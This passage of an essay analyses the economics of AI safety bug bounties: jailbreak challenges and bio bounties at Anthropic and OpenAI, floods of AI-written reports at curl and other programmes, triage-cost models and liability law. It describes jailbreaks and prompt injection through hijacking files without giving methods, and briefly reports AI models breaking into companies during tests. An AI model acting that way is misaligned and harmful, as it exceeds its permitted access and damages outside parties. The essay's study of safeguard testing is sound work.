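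The challenge was cheap for what it revealed. Anthropic paid about 18 cents per interaction and learned within days that outsiders could defeat a system it had designed to resist this kind of attack. Most participants received nothing, but the company paid out $55,000 in total, which was $25,000 more than it had promised. It had offered $20,000 to the first participant with a universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first to pass using several jailbreaks. A developer that wanted only to minimise its costs that week could have kept the extra $25,000, though treating researchers well may make them more likely to come back.

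Anthropic has since raised its maximum bounty twice, to $25,000 for about a week in May 2025 and then to $35,000 in a programme that is still running. Besides finding flaws to repair, the company says it also wants to measure how well its safeguards work and whether its monitoring detects an attack. A report can therefore be worth buying even when the company cannot fix the flaw completely, which the simple model leaves out.

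OpenAI's public safety bounty has had a slower start. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that two submissions had earned rewards a few days after the launch, at an average of $500. By then the security bounty had paid for 417 flaws in about three years, at a recent average of $590.95. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a forum post written before the biology reward doubled in July, counted six safety awards. The average over the most recent three months was $250, the programme's minimum, which implies that every award in that period was for the minimum. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* puts the maximum at $7,500, for severe, consistently reproducible flaws submitted with clear remedies.

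The forum post's author thinks the total was most likely low because OpenAI's products were already fairly robust, but also suggests that too few people may have known about the bounty or that OpenAI may have been accepting as little as it could. Some discoveries that began as safety reports may also have moved to the security bounty and earned a reward there. The number of reports OpenAI rejected, with its reasons, would help decide between these explanations, but the author found no public record of them.

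## Why AI safety reports are costly to check and hard to act on

A developer that bore all the harm from its models would still reject some safety reports, because it could not fix the flaw or because checking the report would cost more than the report was worth. In the simple model, halving the fix rate cuts the bounty by as much as halving the developer's share of the harm. An outsider who knows only that a developer pays nothing for jailbreaks therefore cannot tell whether its fix rate or its share of the harm is low.

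### Patching code and changing a model

Suppose again that a website lets one customer read another's saved conversations. An engineer finds the code that fails to check who is asking, adds the check, and writes a test that repeats the researcher's steps. The test gives the same result every time, and customers reading their own conversations notice no difference.

A language model's answers to dangerous questions about viruses come from its weights, not from a single line of code that the developer could correct. To change this behaviour, the developer has to train the model further, for example on dangerous requests paired with refusals. The model may then refuse the reported request but still answer it when it is reworded or translated. It may also start refusing harmless questions, such as a student's homework. Fixing one reported instance can therefore leave the broader flaw in place,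 and the developer has to test the model again after every change.

A developer can instead add a filter that reads questions and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Suppose people ask a chatbot 10 million biology questions a day and 100 of them are dangerous. A filter that catches 95% of the dangerous questions and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones will block 95 dangerous questions and about 50,000 harmless ones each day. If each wrongly blocked question costs the developer two cents in lost business, the filter costs about $365,000 a year.

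Whether the filter is worth paying for depends on how much of the harm the developer bears. A developer that bears 30% of it would gain from the filter if it prevented more than about $1.2 million of harm a year, while one that bears 3% would need it to prevent about $12 million. If the filter would prevent an amount between those figures, the second developer might call the flaw impractical to fix, meaning that a fix would cost it more than it saves. Refusals also hurt the students who wanted an answer, so society should not want every possible filter.

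It is also hard to tell whether a repair has worked, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose a jailbreak works 20% of the time. If it fails ten times in a row after the developer changes the model, there is still an 11% chance of that result if the change made no difference. Getting this chance below 5% takes 59 failures in a row for an attack that used to work one time in 20, but only five for one that used to work half the time. OpenAI's rule that a prompt injection must work at least half the time therefore saves a lot of repeat testing.

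Researchers saw most of these problems before chatbots became popular. In 2022, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned that patches for machine learning systems often closed a security hole only partly, and were expensive or made the system perform worse. It advised people reporting such flaws to focus on limiting the damage. It also thought that attacks on these systems were brittle and more useful as warnings than as real threats. That view now looks less accurate, since outsiders took only days to find a universal jailbreak in Anthropic's 2025 challenge.

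CSET also expected responsibility for security to move from vendors to users, and there are signs of this. GitHub, which hosts software projects, explained its position in a May 2026 post, *Raising the bar*. If a user gives an AI tool a stranger's file and text in that file hijacks the tool, GitHub generally regards trusting the file as the user's decision. A flaw that is hard to fix can therefore cost the developer less, because the developer tells customers to look out for it. But GitHub takes the same view of ordinary malicious code that users choose to download, so the policy isn't specific to AI.

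### How large the difference is

The best figure on repairs is Google's one in six, mentioned earlier. However, Google had already excluded the kinds of AI flaw it thought unsuitable, and the figure counts reports that led it to reduce a problem, not necessarily remove it.

Conventional patches are also less complete than the example of the saved conversations suggests. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free program that other software uses to transfer data. He says that whenever the project announces a set of fixes, people immediately use AI tools to search for similar mistakes in nearby code and for anything the fixes missed. AI-written patches are worse, and in an August 2026 test by the password company 1Password, 49.3% of them left at least one existing way to exploit the flaw, according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026).

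Still, programmers can sometimes remove a whole class of mistake from their code. In September 2026, curl's maintainers confirmed a serious flaw in which the program used memory after releasing it. They were already redesigning the code to look up each transfer by an identifier instead of a stored memory address, which makes such mistakes much less dangerous. A developer can do something comparable for prompt injection by limiting what an assistant may do without asking. A jailbreak that only produces a harmful answer has no obvious equivalent fix.

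Some AI safety problems have one cause that is easy to fix and another that is hard to fix. Before Anthropic's models broke into real companies, a report about the test machines' internet connection would have been much more likely to lead to a fix than one about the models' recklessness, although both concerned the same harm.

### The flood of AI-written reports

Bounties attracted many bad reports before AI could write them. Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* reports that the security company received 7,091 submissions to its public bounty over roughly eight years and paid for 1,343 flaws, or 19%. The share at curl was a little lower until 2025, when it fell sharply.

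Curl had run its bug bounty with HackerOne since April 2019, confirming 87 vulnerabilities and paying researchers more than $100,000. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that more than 15% of submissions in earlier years were real vulnerabilities, but fewer than 5% were from the start of 2025. Some were obvious "AI slop", while others looked plausible and took a long time to disprove. Stenberg tried requiring people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it, according to the Linux news site LWN. Banning people did not work well either, because they could open new accounts. The bounty ended on 31 January 2026.

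The Internet Bug Bounty, an outside fund, had paid curl's rewards for many years, so ending them saved the maintainers time but hardly any money. The same people would still suffer from a flaw in curl. Curl is therefore good evidence that the time spent handling reports can lead a developer to end a bounty even when the developer's share of the harm hasn't changed.

It is less clear that the bounty caused the flood of reports. Stenberg suspected it did, but HackerOne's figures showed no meaningful rise in reports to other open-source projects with bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails. In late February, he wrote in *curl security moves again* (2026) that the flood had largely stopped. On 1 March curl resumed taking reports through HackerOne, still without rewards, and the volume soon rose to more than double the 2025 rate.

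These new reports were much better. The confirmed share returned to about 15 or 16%, even though nearly every report showed signs of AI assistance, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of a post by Stenberg. The end of the bounty may have driven away the people who were inventing flaws, or the AI tools may have improved.

Good reports also take work, because somebody has to confirm the flaw, repair it and write a public notice. By June curl was getting more than one report a day and had a record 13 vulnerabilities to announce with its next release. The project refused all vulnerability reports in July. Since 26 October curl, which still pays no rewards, has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where others can help, and has kept only the serious ones private. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws.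 He says the maintainers are overloaded and that many of the new findings depend on odd combinations of options that nobody is likely to use.

In the simple model, a valid report costs the same to handle however many arrive. Curl's experience suggests that in a small team the cost rises with volume, because each extra report takes time from more important work.

### How platforms and companies responded

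On 10 March 2026, Bugcrowd announced that its report queues had grown by more than 334% in three weeks. It blamed inexperienced researchers who did not check what their AI tools produced, and automated systems that submitted reports in bulk. It also blamed security firms that were training AI on its customers' systems. These firms submitted thin reports from multiple accounts and used Bugcrowd's verdicts as free training labels to teach their AI what a valid flaw looks like.

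Bugcrowd said it would permanently ban accounts that mass-submit reports. Anyone with ten invalid reports must prove their identity before sending more, and ten in a row can lead to a 30-day suspension. Bugcrowd later added CAPTCHAs and limits on how fast people can submit.

GitHub first tightened its requirements in a May post, which required a working demonstration of harm and replaced cash with branded merchandise for reports that lead to a fix but involve no significant security risk. Since 27 July, a critical flaw has earned $10,000 in the public programme and at least $30,000 in a permanent invitation-only one, according to GitHub's *Next chapter* (2026). The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) reports that the public programme previously paid $20,000 to $30,000 or more for such a flaw. Researchers without a good record on HackerOne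 get up to four initial submissions to build one.

A researcher qualifies for GitHub's private programme with one critical finding or seven minor ones. Talented newcomers can therefore still join, and such newcomers accounted for much of the extra output when Google raised its rewards in 2024. But a newcomer's first critical finding now earns at most half of what it did before, so some may not look for one.

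Google's bug bounty programme for open-source software received 192 reports in 2025 and paid just under $330,000 for 62 of them, almost a third, according to heise online's *Google: $17.1 million paid out in bug bounty program 2025*. In March 2026 Google warned of a surge in AI-generated reports, some describing bugs that did not exist, as Keverenge (2026) recounts in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*.

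Google describes its October halt to reports of product vulnerabilities as a pause and has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027, according to ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* (2026). It has not promised to start accepting those reports again then. The programme still takes reports about its software supply chain (the systems that build and distribute the code), according to Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program*.

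Some closures have less clear causes. The Internet Bug Bounty paused submissions on 27 March, and HackerOne, which runs it, pointed to the growth of AI-assisted research. Intel replaced a bounty of up to $100,000 with an unpaid disclosure programme and gave no reason, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel suspends bug bounty program that paid up to $100,000 per flaw*.

### What bad reports do to a safety bounty

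When a smaller share of reports is valid, each valid report costs more to handle, even if checking takes no longer. Suppose it costs $1,500 to check a report. If 15% are valid, the developer checks about 6.7 reports for each valid one and spends $10,000, the handling cost in the earlier examples. If only 5% are valid, as at curl in 2025, it checks 20 and spends $30,000. The table keeps total harm at $1,000,000 and the fix rate at 0.9.

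| Valid share of reports | Handling cost per valid report | Bounty if the developer bears 30% of the harm | Bounty if it bears 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $10,000 | $130,000 | $8,500 |
| 10% | $15,000 | $127,500 | $6,000 |
| 5% | $30,000 | $120,000 | none |

The developer that bears 30% of the harm barely changes its offer, while the one that bears 3% closes its programme. Both could truthfully say they made the change because of the flood of reports, as Google did.

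AI safety reports may also cost more to check than conventional bug reports, which an engineer can often settle by running the researcher's code. Anyone can send in a chatbot's alarming answer about a pathogen, but only someone trained in biology can tell whether it would help an attacker. The difficulty of checking such answers gives Anthropic and OpenAI a reason besides secrecy to make people apply to their biological bounties.

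### When barriers keep out good researchers

Entry requirements also burden the people a company wants to hear from. Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, ask when such rules help the software vendor. They extend Gal-Or and colleagues' model of the race between researchers and attackers by adding two costs. Researchers face a participation cost, such as the time needed to build a working demonstration or a deposit they might lose, and they join only if they expect the rewards of searching to cover it. The vendor faces a triage cost that rises with the total amount of searching. Attackers don't face the participation cost because they don't submit reports.

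In simplified form, the vendor's cost is

damage from attacks + bounties + β × number of researchers × effort of each

β is the cost of handling the reports that one unit of searching produces. In the main example, when a platform raises the participation cost by 36%, the number of expert researchers falls from about 26 to 9. With fewer rivals, those who stay each search about 17% harder, but total searching falls by 60%.

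| Triage burden (β) | Vendor's cost before the rule | Vendor's cost after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.10 | 14.28 | +1.18 |
| 0.2 | 14.95 | 15.01 | +0.06 |
| 0.4 | 16.80 | 15.75 | −1.05 |

The units are arbitrary. With no triage burden, the vendor saves about 2.4 in bounties but suffers about 3.6 more in damage, because attackers win more of the races. The saving on triage grows as β rises, while the extra damage stays the same. The vendor breaks even when β is about 0.211 and benefits from the rule when β is higher.

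When researchers leave, a platform might not notice that the group as a whole finds fewer flaws. Each remaining researcher's chance of winning a race rises from 1.7% to 2.3%, so figures for the average researcher improve.

The threshold also depends on what an attack costs the vendor, falling from 0.211 when an attack costs 30 to 0.118 when it costs 10. Oyama and colleagues emphasise that vendors with a lot to lose suffer most from the rules. For AI safety, vendors with little to lose matter more, because a developer that bears little of the harm will find it profitable to put up barriers at a triage burden that would not justify them for a developer that bore more.

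These results apply to a vendor that keeps its bounty fixed when the rules change. In the main example, a vendor that keeps adjusting its bounty never gains from the barrier, because it could already have reduced the number of researchers by paying less. But such a vendor may gain if people would take part even without pay, because it cannot cut the bounty below zero. Many safety reports come through unpaid forms, so this exception may describe AI developers better than the main example does.

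Oyama and colleagues argue that society loses more than the vendor does, because users bear some of the extra damage and researchers no longer receive the bounties that the vendor saves. I find the point about users more convincing, since researchers who leave lose their bounties but also save the time they would have spent searching. When most of the harm falls on strangers, society's loss could be much larger than the vendor's, and a barrier that benefits the developer could still be bad for everyone else.

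The most serious limitation is that the model contains no low-quality reports. It assumes that every report costs the same to process and that the number of reports rises with honest searching, so it leaves out keeping out junk, the main benefit that Bugcrowd and GitHub hope for. The model is therefore better at describing the harm barriers do than at showing whether they are worthwhile. The threshold is also not a sum of money that a company could compare with its own records, and it ranges from 0.03 to 0.20 under more modest assumptions about how often attackers win. But in all 14 versions that Oyama and colleagues tried, the barrier hurt the vendor when triage was cheap enough.

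A filter that removed only worthless reports would avoid the problem, but it is hard to build. Oyama and colleagues cite the security company GitGuardian, whose reports of leaked private keys were closed without payment. Reviewers wanted proof that the keys could do damage, and getting it would have required carrying out an attack. A similar demand would be worse for biological jailbreaks, because no responsible researcher could prove that a chatbot's instructions work by following them.

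### Cheaper checking and in-house discovery

AI can help check reports as well as write them. Bugcrowd uses it to sort submissions, remove duplicates and send the rest to the right people, according to Bugcrowd's *Sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation*. The company gives no figures for how much staff time this saves. It does not try to reject everything written with AI, because detectors make too many mistakes and some of the best research now uses AI. Google has asked outsiders for concise reports with little more than a reproducer (code that triggers the bug), according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*.

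Some of the work of checking safety reports should be easy to automate. A developer can rerun a reported jailbreak hundreds of times for very little money, which mostly solves the problem of a model's answers varying between runs. It could also have another model grade the results, though that model, like an untrained human, might accept a convincing but useless recipe. Deciding which harms matter and what to do about them will probably stay slow for longer.

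Companies are also finding more flaws themselves. TechRadar reports that Microsoft's monthly update fixed 79 flaws in March 2026 and 966 in September, and links the rise to Microsoft's use of Anthropic's Mythos model. Google's *How we're securing the AI frontier* describes AI systems that look for vulnerabilities and another, CodeMender, that repairs them.

This makes an outside report less valuable whenever the developer would have found the flaw anyway. Suppose the developer's own tools would find 80% of flaws before they did any harm. With a handling cost of $10,000, a developer that bears 30% of the harm would cut its bounty from $130,000 to $22,000, and one that bears 3% would stop paying. The best bounty for society would still be $170,000, because the flaws the tools don't find in time would hurt other people as much as before.

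In-house tools have not replaced outsiders so far. Google cut some individual rewards but expected to pay more in total in 2026 than its record $17.1 million in 2025. Its revised Android and Chrome bounties concentrate on flaws that automated tools struggle to find, according to Help Net Security. A researcher at Anthropic, using the company's new scanner for open-source software, reported curl's serious flaw in September. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a separate batch of 45 findings from a tool called OSS-Scanner, of which curl confirmed only five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. To curl's maintainers, these were all outside reports that they still had to check.

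Developers have an advantage over outsiders in investigating how AI models behave because they can search their own records, as Anthropic did. But a search can come too late, as it did for Hugging Face.

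## Publicity, evidence and other private reasons to run a programme or avoid one

Anthropic pays for jailbreak reports partly to fix flaws and partly to measure how well its safeguards work. A developer may also want others to see that it is looking for flaws. But it may not want to learn about a flaw if the knowledge would embarrass it, help somebody sue it or delay a product.

### Evidence that safeguards work

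Anthropic's jailbreak bounty is tied to a rule the company set for itself. In 2023 it pledged not to release certain models until it had safety measures that could contain them. According to TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic*, the company argues that this policy gives it an economic reason to build the measures in time, since it would otherwise lose customers. In May 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced a short bounty to test filters that it said would help it meet the policy's "ASL-3" standard. The standard applies to models that could substantially help someone with basic scientific training make biological or similar weapons. The bounty closed on 18 May. Four days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the standard and moved the participants to a new bounty on that model.

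Delaying a release can cost a developer far more than paying a bounty. Anthropic's revenue was then running at over $2 billion a year. If a new model added 5% to that, each week of delay would mean about $1.9 million in lost revenue, or 77 times the top reward on offer. A developer in this position might pay for jailbreaks even if it bore none of the harm they cause, as long as the results helped it release on time.

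A developer that wants evidence for a release decision should focus its testing on the dangers named in its policy and do that testing before the release. Anthropic did both in May 2025. OpenAI's biology bounties cover a similar danger, but OpenAI told applicants in both *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) that the model was already in use. The bounties' results could improve the safeguards but came too late to affect the release decision.

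A developer can also learn from a prize that nobody wins, provided enough capable people tried. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that outsiders could find a universal jailbreak, and that if so, each participant would have a 10% chance of finding it. If 20 people fail, the chance that outsiders could find one falls to about 11%. If five people fail, it falls only to 37%. The developer knows how many people tried, but outsiders often don't, so a company could truthfully announce that nobody had broken its safeguards after a very weak test. Anthropic published the unflattering result of its February 2025 challenge, which is some evidence that it wanted a real test. But in May 2025 it was the only judge of whether it had kept to its own policy, and TIME noted that breaking the policy carried no outside penalty except possible damage to its reputation.

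### Publicity and recruitment

A bounty reassures some people who will never read its results. Levermore, in the Rethink Priorities report, advised organisers to consider how a public bounty could earn the trust of customers, governments and others. A developer that mainly wanted this trust would choose a well-known danger, announce the bounty around the time of a release, and advertise a large prize that it rarely had to pay.

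OpenAI's biology bounties fit this description fairly well. The July 2025, September 2025 and April 2026 bounties each covered a single model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered its main prize only to the first person whose jailbreak got the model to answer all five test questions, so the prize would cost the same however many people succeeded. But a company that only wanted to find dangerous flaws might do much the same, since biological weapons are among the worst dangers and new models are the least tested. In July 2026 OpenAI made the programme permanent, which is harder to explain as publicity for a launch.

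Developers compete for a small number of skilled staff as well as for customers. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that many of the company's recruits had joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down about this, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few people have done so. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this dynamic but sees a possible flaw. Someone who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise its practices whether or not they influenced her, so other companies could be misled about what recruits want. The quoted passage also doesn't single out bounties, so it is weak evidence that they help with hiring.

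A developer can also use a bounty to find recruits directly. Levermore thought bounties might be worth running for this reason even if they added little to the testing companies already do. A developer looking for unknown talent would open the programme to anyone, publish a leaderboard and encourage winners to write about their work. Anthropic and OpenAI instead choose participants for their jailbreak programmes from applications, and Anthropic lets its participants say they took part but not what they found. Recruitment is therefore unlikely to be the main purpose of these programmes, though it may be a useful by-product.

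### Reasons not to be told

Levermore expected safety bounties to get worse press than security bounties, because harm from AI systems more often falls on the public. He suggested gentler names such as "feedback contest", which OpenAI had already used in 2022. He also expected organisers to limit the scope of their programmes to avoid bad publicity, which might help explain why public bounties exclude jailbreaks while private ones pay for some of the most alarming jailbreaks.

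Bad news can also delay a product. In November 2026, Anthropic put off the general release of some frontier models until it had better systems to detect and prevent misuse, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Amodei called the delays costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

A small risk of delay can make a report unwelcome. In the second row of the first table, where the developer bears 3% of the harm, a valid report is worth $17,000 to it after handling costs. Suppose the report also has a 1% chance of delaying a release by a week, which would cost $1.9 million. The expected cost of $19,000 is more than the report is worth, so the developer would rather not receive it. Given the same risk, a developer that bears 30% of the harm would cut its bounty only from $130,000 to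 about $120,000.

Investors may not mind a delay as much as this suggests. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced safety measures that included a six-week delay in training its next model, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The shares had been trading for only 11 days, though, and the rise could have had other causes.

The legal reason for avoiding knowledge predates AI. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argued that American courts in effect penalised manufacturers for testing. Someone who developed cancer years after using a product had to produce scientific evidence that the product caused it. The manufacturer's own research might supply that evidence, and if the manufacturer did none, the plaintiff had nothing to use. Wagner reported that no toxicity research was available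 for more than 80% of the chemicals on sale.

That figure fits her argument but doesn't prove it, since a company might skip testing because of its cost rather than to avoid lawsuits. Wagner found no earlier attempt to measure how liability rules affect testing for such harms. She also thought the argument might fail for harms that appear immediately, because victims can then show the cause more easily. The harm from a break-in by an AI agent is often of this kind. Misuse by an anonymous fraudster is closer to the chemical cases she discussed, because the victim can rarely show which model the fraudster used or whether it made any difference. *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner 2024) went further and argued that many corporations had postponed or reduced their liability by controlling the research into their own products.

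The best evidence from computer security concerns what companies write down. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on interviews with more than 60 lawyers, investigators, insurers and others who deal with cyberattacks. About half of the 23 lawyers routinely told investigators not to write a final report on a breach, and none encouraged one in every case. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked him for a formal report in less than 5% of cases. Many of the lawyers no longer trusted the courts to keep such reports confidential after two court rulings, one of them in 2020 on a breach at the bank Capital One. They especially disliked written recommendations, because a client that ignored one and was attacked again would look negligent.

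Some lawyers toned down alarming assessments made before an attack or kept them as drafts, but most of the people interviewed thought the danger of companies avoiding tests altogether was more theoretical than real, because the tests helped a company enough to make the legal risk worth taking. This is reassuring about conventional security, but if a test mainly protects third parties, the company takes the same legal risk for less benefit.

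A bounty also makes it harder to avoid a written record. A lawyer can ask a consultant to deliver bad news by telephone, but an outsider's report arrives in writing, with a date and usually a demonstration. If the company rejects the report and somebody later suffers the harm it described, the company can't easily claim that it didn't know. A company worried about this would want no reporting channel, and Piao and colleagues found that 36% of the firms in their sample had none, though many of those firms may just not have got around to setting one up.

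A written record is also useful inside a company. The investigators told Schwarcz and colleagues that without a written report, IT staff struggle to persuade managers to pay for better security. Employees who want a safer model might likewise welcome a bounty report because it creates a written record, which is also why the company's lawyers dislike it.

Former researchers at Meta have alleged much more deliberate avoidance. In September 2025 they told the US Congress that the company had suppressed their work on risks to children using its virtual reality products. Six current and former employees alleged that lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes vetoed safety research to "establish plausible deniability", according to AFP's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025). If they are right, Meta's lawyers began doing this after Congress started scrutinising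 the company in 2021, so outside pressure can make a company less willing to investigate risks.

Economic theory doesn't settle whether companies will test too little. Lee's *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk* models a seller that must pay for harm nobody could have foreseen. The seller has a reason to test too much in secret, so that it can fix or withdraw a harmful product before the public notices, and a reason to test too little, because a whistleblower might leak a bad result. Ayouni, Friehe and Gabuthy's *Ignorance Is Bliss?* models defendants who can find out at no cost how much they were at fault. They may avoid finding out to protect how they see themselves, but not to protect their reputation. The model is about people in lawsuits, so it may not carry over to companies. If it does, people who take pride in being careful may sometimes prefer not to know whether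 they were at fault.

Nobody seems to have measured whether AI developers avoid safety reports. The evidence is clearer that they sometimes keep quiet about what they already know. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May 2026, and Google disclosed this in September after a Wall Street Journal inquiry, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

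### Paying for secrecy

A private bounty lets a developer learn about a flaw with less risk of headlines. One stated aim of Anthropic's programme is to encourage people to report jailbreaks that are already public through a single legitimate channel. A developer with this aim would want to hear about known jailbreaks as well as new ones, even if it paid only for new ones. Since May 2025 Anthropic has also taken reports of biological jailbreaks that people come across on social media. These reports are useful whatever else the company hopes to gain, because it can't block a technique it hasn't seen.

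Anthropic's secrecy rules cover both resolved and unresolved jailbreaks. Participants also need permission to reveal almost anything else about the programme, including the test questions, the filters, the models and the other participants. Anthropic, however, may publish what they submit or use it indefinitely.

Levermore worried that payment would persuade people to report privately what they would otherwise have posted in public. In early 2023, for example, users got Microsoft's Bing chatbot (Sydney) to say alarming things and shared them. Akash Wasil told Levermore that the episode had done very little harm and had led policymakers to invite AI safety researchers to talk to them. If Microsoft had bought those conversations under a non-disclosure agreement, it might have fixed the chatbot just as quickly, but policymakers would have had less reason to pay attention.

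Levermore still thought that a bounty was more likely than an audit to end in public disclosure, because many participants would have no contract with the company or personal ties to it. This reason applies much less to the current jailbreak programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI, where the developer chooses the participants and all of them sign non-disclosure agreements.

The case for secrecy is that a published jailbreak helps attackers, since even a "resolved" one may still work with small changes or on another company's model. Alex Rice of HackerOne argued to Levermore that well-resourced people with bad intentions would probably find dangerous techniques anyway. That is a good reason to pay well-intentioned people to look first, but not to publish what they find, since less capable attackers could then use it too. Secrecy seems right for a working method of getting instructions for a biological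 weapon, but it would have been much harder to justify for the Bing conversations, which mostly embarrassed Microsoft.

A programme can warn the public without helping attackers. Levermore wanted organisers to publish submissions by default, black out dangerous details and give public reasons for anything they withheld. He also wanted them to commit to this in advance, because a company might become less willing to publish once it had seen the results. For biological jailbreaks, a developer could publish how many people tried, how many succeeded and how long each jailbreak kept working. These figures would help attackers little, so keeping them secret mainly protects the developer.

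The companies that run bounty platforms are unlikely to insist on openness. The Algorithmic Justice League, a group that studies harm from biased software, examined them in a 2022 report, *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms?*, by Kenway, François and colleagues. The report found that the owner of the software usually has the right to prevent disclosure, and that platforms tend to favour the owners, who pay them, for example when deciding whether a bug report can become public. It recommended that programmes guarantee some form of public disclosure, according to AIhub's *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms?* (2022).

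### What happened to bias bounties

A bias bounty pays people to show that software treats some groups unfairly. The people treated unfairly are often not the company's paying customers, so a company that cared only about its own losses would have little reason to run such a bounty.

Twitter held the first algorithmic bias bounty in the summer of 2021. Entrants examined an algorithm that chose which part of a picture to show. Users had already complained that it favoured white faces. Entrants found that it also favoured younger, slimmer faces, rarely picked out people with white hair, and favoured English text over Arabic, according to Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*.

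The contest carried little risk for Twitter because the company had already confirmed the bias in its own published study and had begun to stop cropping pictures automatically. Kayser-Bril, in *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*, called the cropping algorithm relatively unimportant and pointed out that Twitter had not opened the algorithms that arrange users' timelines or match them with advertisements. The contest was also cheap. Five winners shared $7,000, about 25 other entrants received nothing, and a member of Twitter's ethics team said the team would have needed a year to find the same biases.

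But a company interested only in publicity would not have needed to release the algorithm's code and publish the findings, as Twitter did. The contest seems to have happened largely because of Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's team on ethics in machine learning. She had the idea three years earlier at DEF CON, a hacking conference. She thought Twitter was the first large technology company whose leaders might accept it, and she won over its chief technology officer, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter’s decision to open up its image cropping* (2021). She told Platformer, in *How Twitter got research right*, that companies often respond only to the loudest complaints, and that affected groups may know nobody inside the company who could help.

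A programme that depends on committed staff is likely to be small and to end when they leave. Twitter's contest lasted a week. After Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, it dismissed Chowdhury's team, as *Elon Musk Has Fired Twitter's 'Ethical AI' Team* reported.

Other companies had seemed likely to copy the idea. The research firm Forrester predicted that at least five large companies would introduce bias bounties in 2022, and HackerOne said a handful of its clients were considering bounties for flaws in AI systems, according to Built In's *Should Your Company Put a Bounty on Biased Algorithms?*. Kenway and colleagues also expected bounties to keep spreading beyond security. But self-interest easily explains some of their examples. Rockstar Games, for instance, paid for reports of errors in its cheat-detection system, which could wrongly accuse its own customers.

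The forecasts were wrong about bias bounties. In 2023 Levermore knew of only two companies, Twitter and OpenAI, that had run bounties for any kind of harm from AI. He wrote that bias bounties hadn't spread beyond people who already cared a lot about bias, and took this as a sign that safety bounties would not spread by themselves either. Since then Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all set up lasting programmes for AI flaws, but these mostly cover biological weapons or harm to customers. Piao and colleagues found that very few companies accept reports of problems such as discrimination.

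## How liability, reporting laws and insurance shift costs to developers

Companies lost interest in bias bounties partly because they lost little when their software treated strangers unfairly. Courts can increase that loss by making companies compensate victims, regulators can fine them for hiding incidents, and insurers can charge them more for taking risks. In the simple model, if these measures raised the developer's share of harm from 3% to 30%, the developer's best bounty would rise from $8,500 to $130,000.

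A developer that faces higher costs could respond without spending more on outside researchers, such as by delaying a release, hiring its own testers, making its models refuse more questions or dropping a risky product. It might even try to learn less about its products' flaws if knowing about them would make it pay more.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence law, a victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Strict liability makes the developer pay for harm it causes, however careful it was.

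Under negligence, a developer that has already taken reasonable care would not have to pay for harm from a flaw it missed, so finding one more flaw saves it nothing in damages. Under strict liability, it would have to pay regardless of care, so every flaw it repairs reduces what it expects to pay. Strict liability should therefore lead developers to search more, at least for flaws they can fix.

Negligence law could still lead developers to fund bounties if courts came to see them as part of reasonable care. Developers would then need a programme that satisfied a jury, but such a programme might not be very good. A victim would also find it hard to win by arguing that the developer should have offered a bounty, because she would have to show that somebody would have reported the flaw that hurt her and that the developer would have fixed it in time.

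Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which defends negligence as the main basis for AI lawsuits, suggests that this problem of proof is less serious. American courts often relax the rules on causation when the defendant was clearly careless. For example, if a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, a court may presume that the customer would have heeded a warning. A court could perhaps similarly presume that better testing would have found a flaw.

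A developer that ignored a report would be much easier to find negligent than one that never received it. Negligence law therefore gives developers a strong reason to act on reports they receive, but only a weak reason to invite them.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, has a different objection to negligence. He argues in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his longer article, that the victim has to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and that not building the system doesn't count as one. Ramakrishnan thinks a court could find that releasing a dangerous model was itself careless. He found no case in which an AI developer defended itself by claiming that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. An outsider's earlier report of the same behaviour would be very damaging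 to that defence.

### The law in the United States and Europe

American courts haven't settled whether software is a product, which matters because some forms of product liability are strict. A California court decided in 2023 that social media platforms were not products, though it let negligence claims against them continue. In 2025, a federal court in Florida treated a chatbot as a product in a case against Character Technologies. Ramakrishnan points out that even if AI models are products, product liability covers only things a company sells or distributes. It would not cover a model that broke into somebody's systems during an internal test, but negligence law might.

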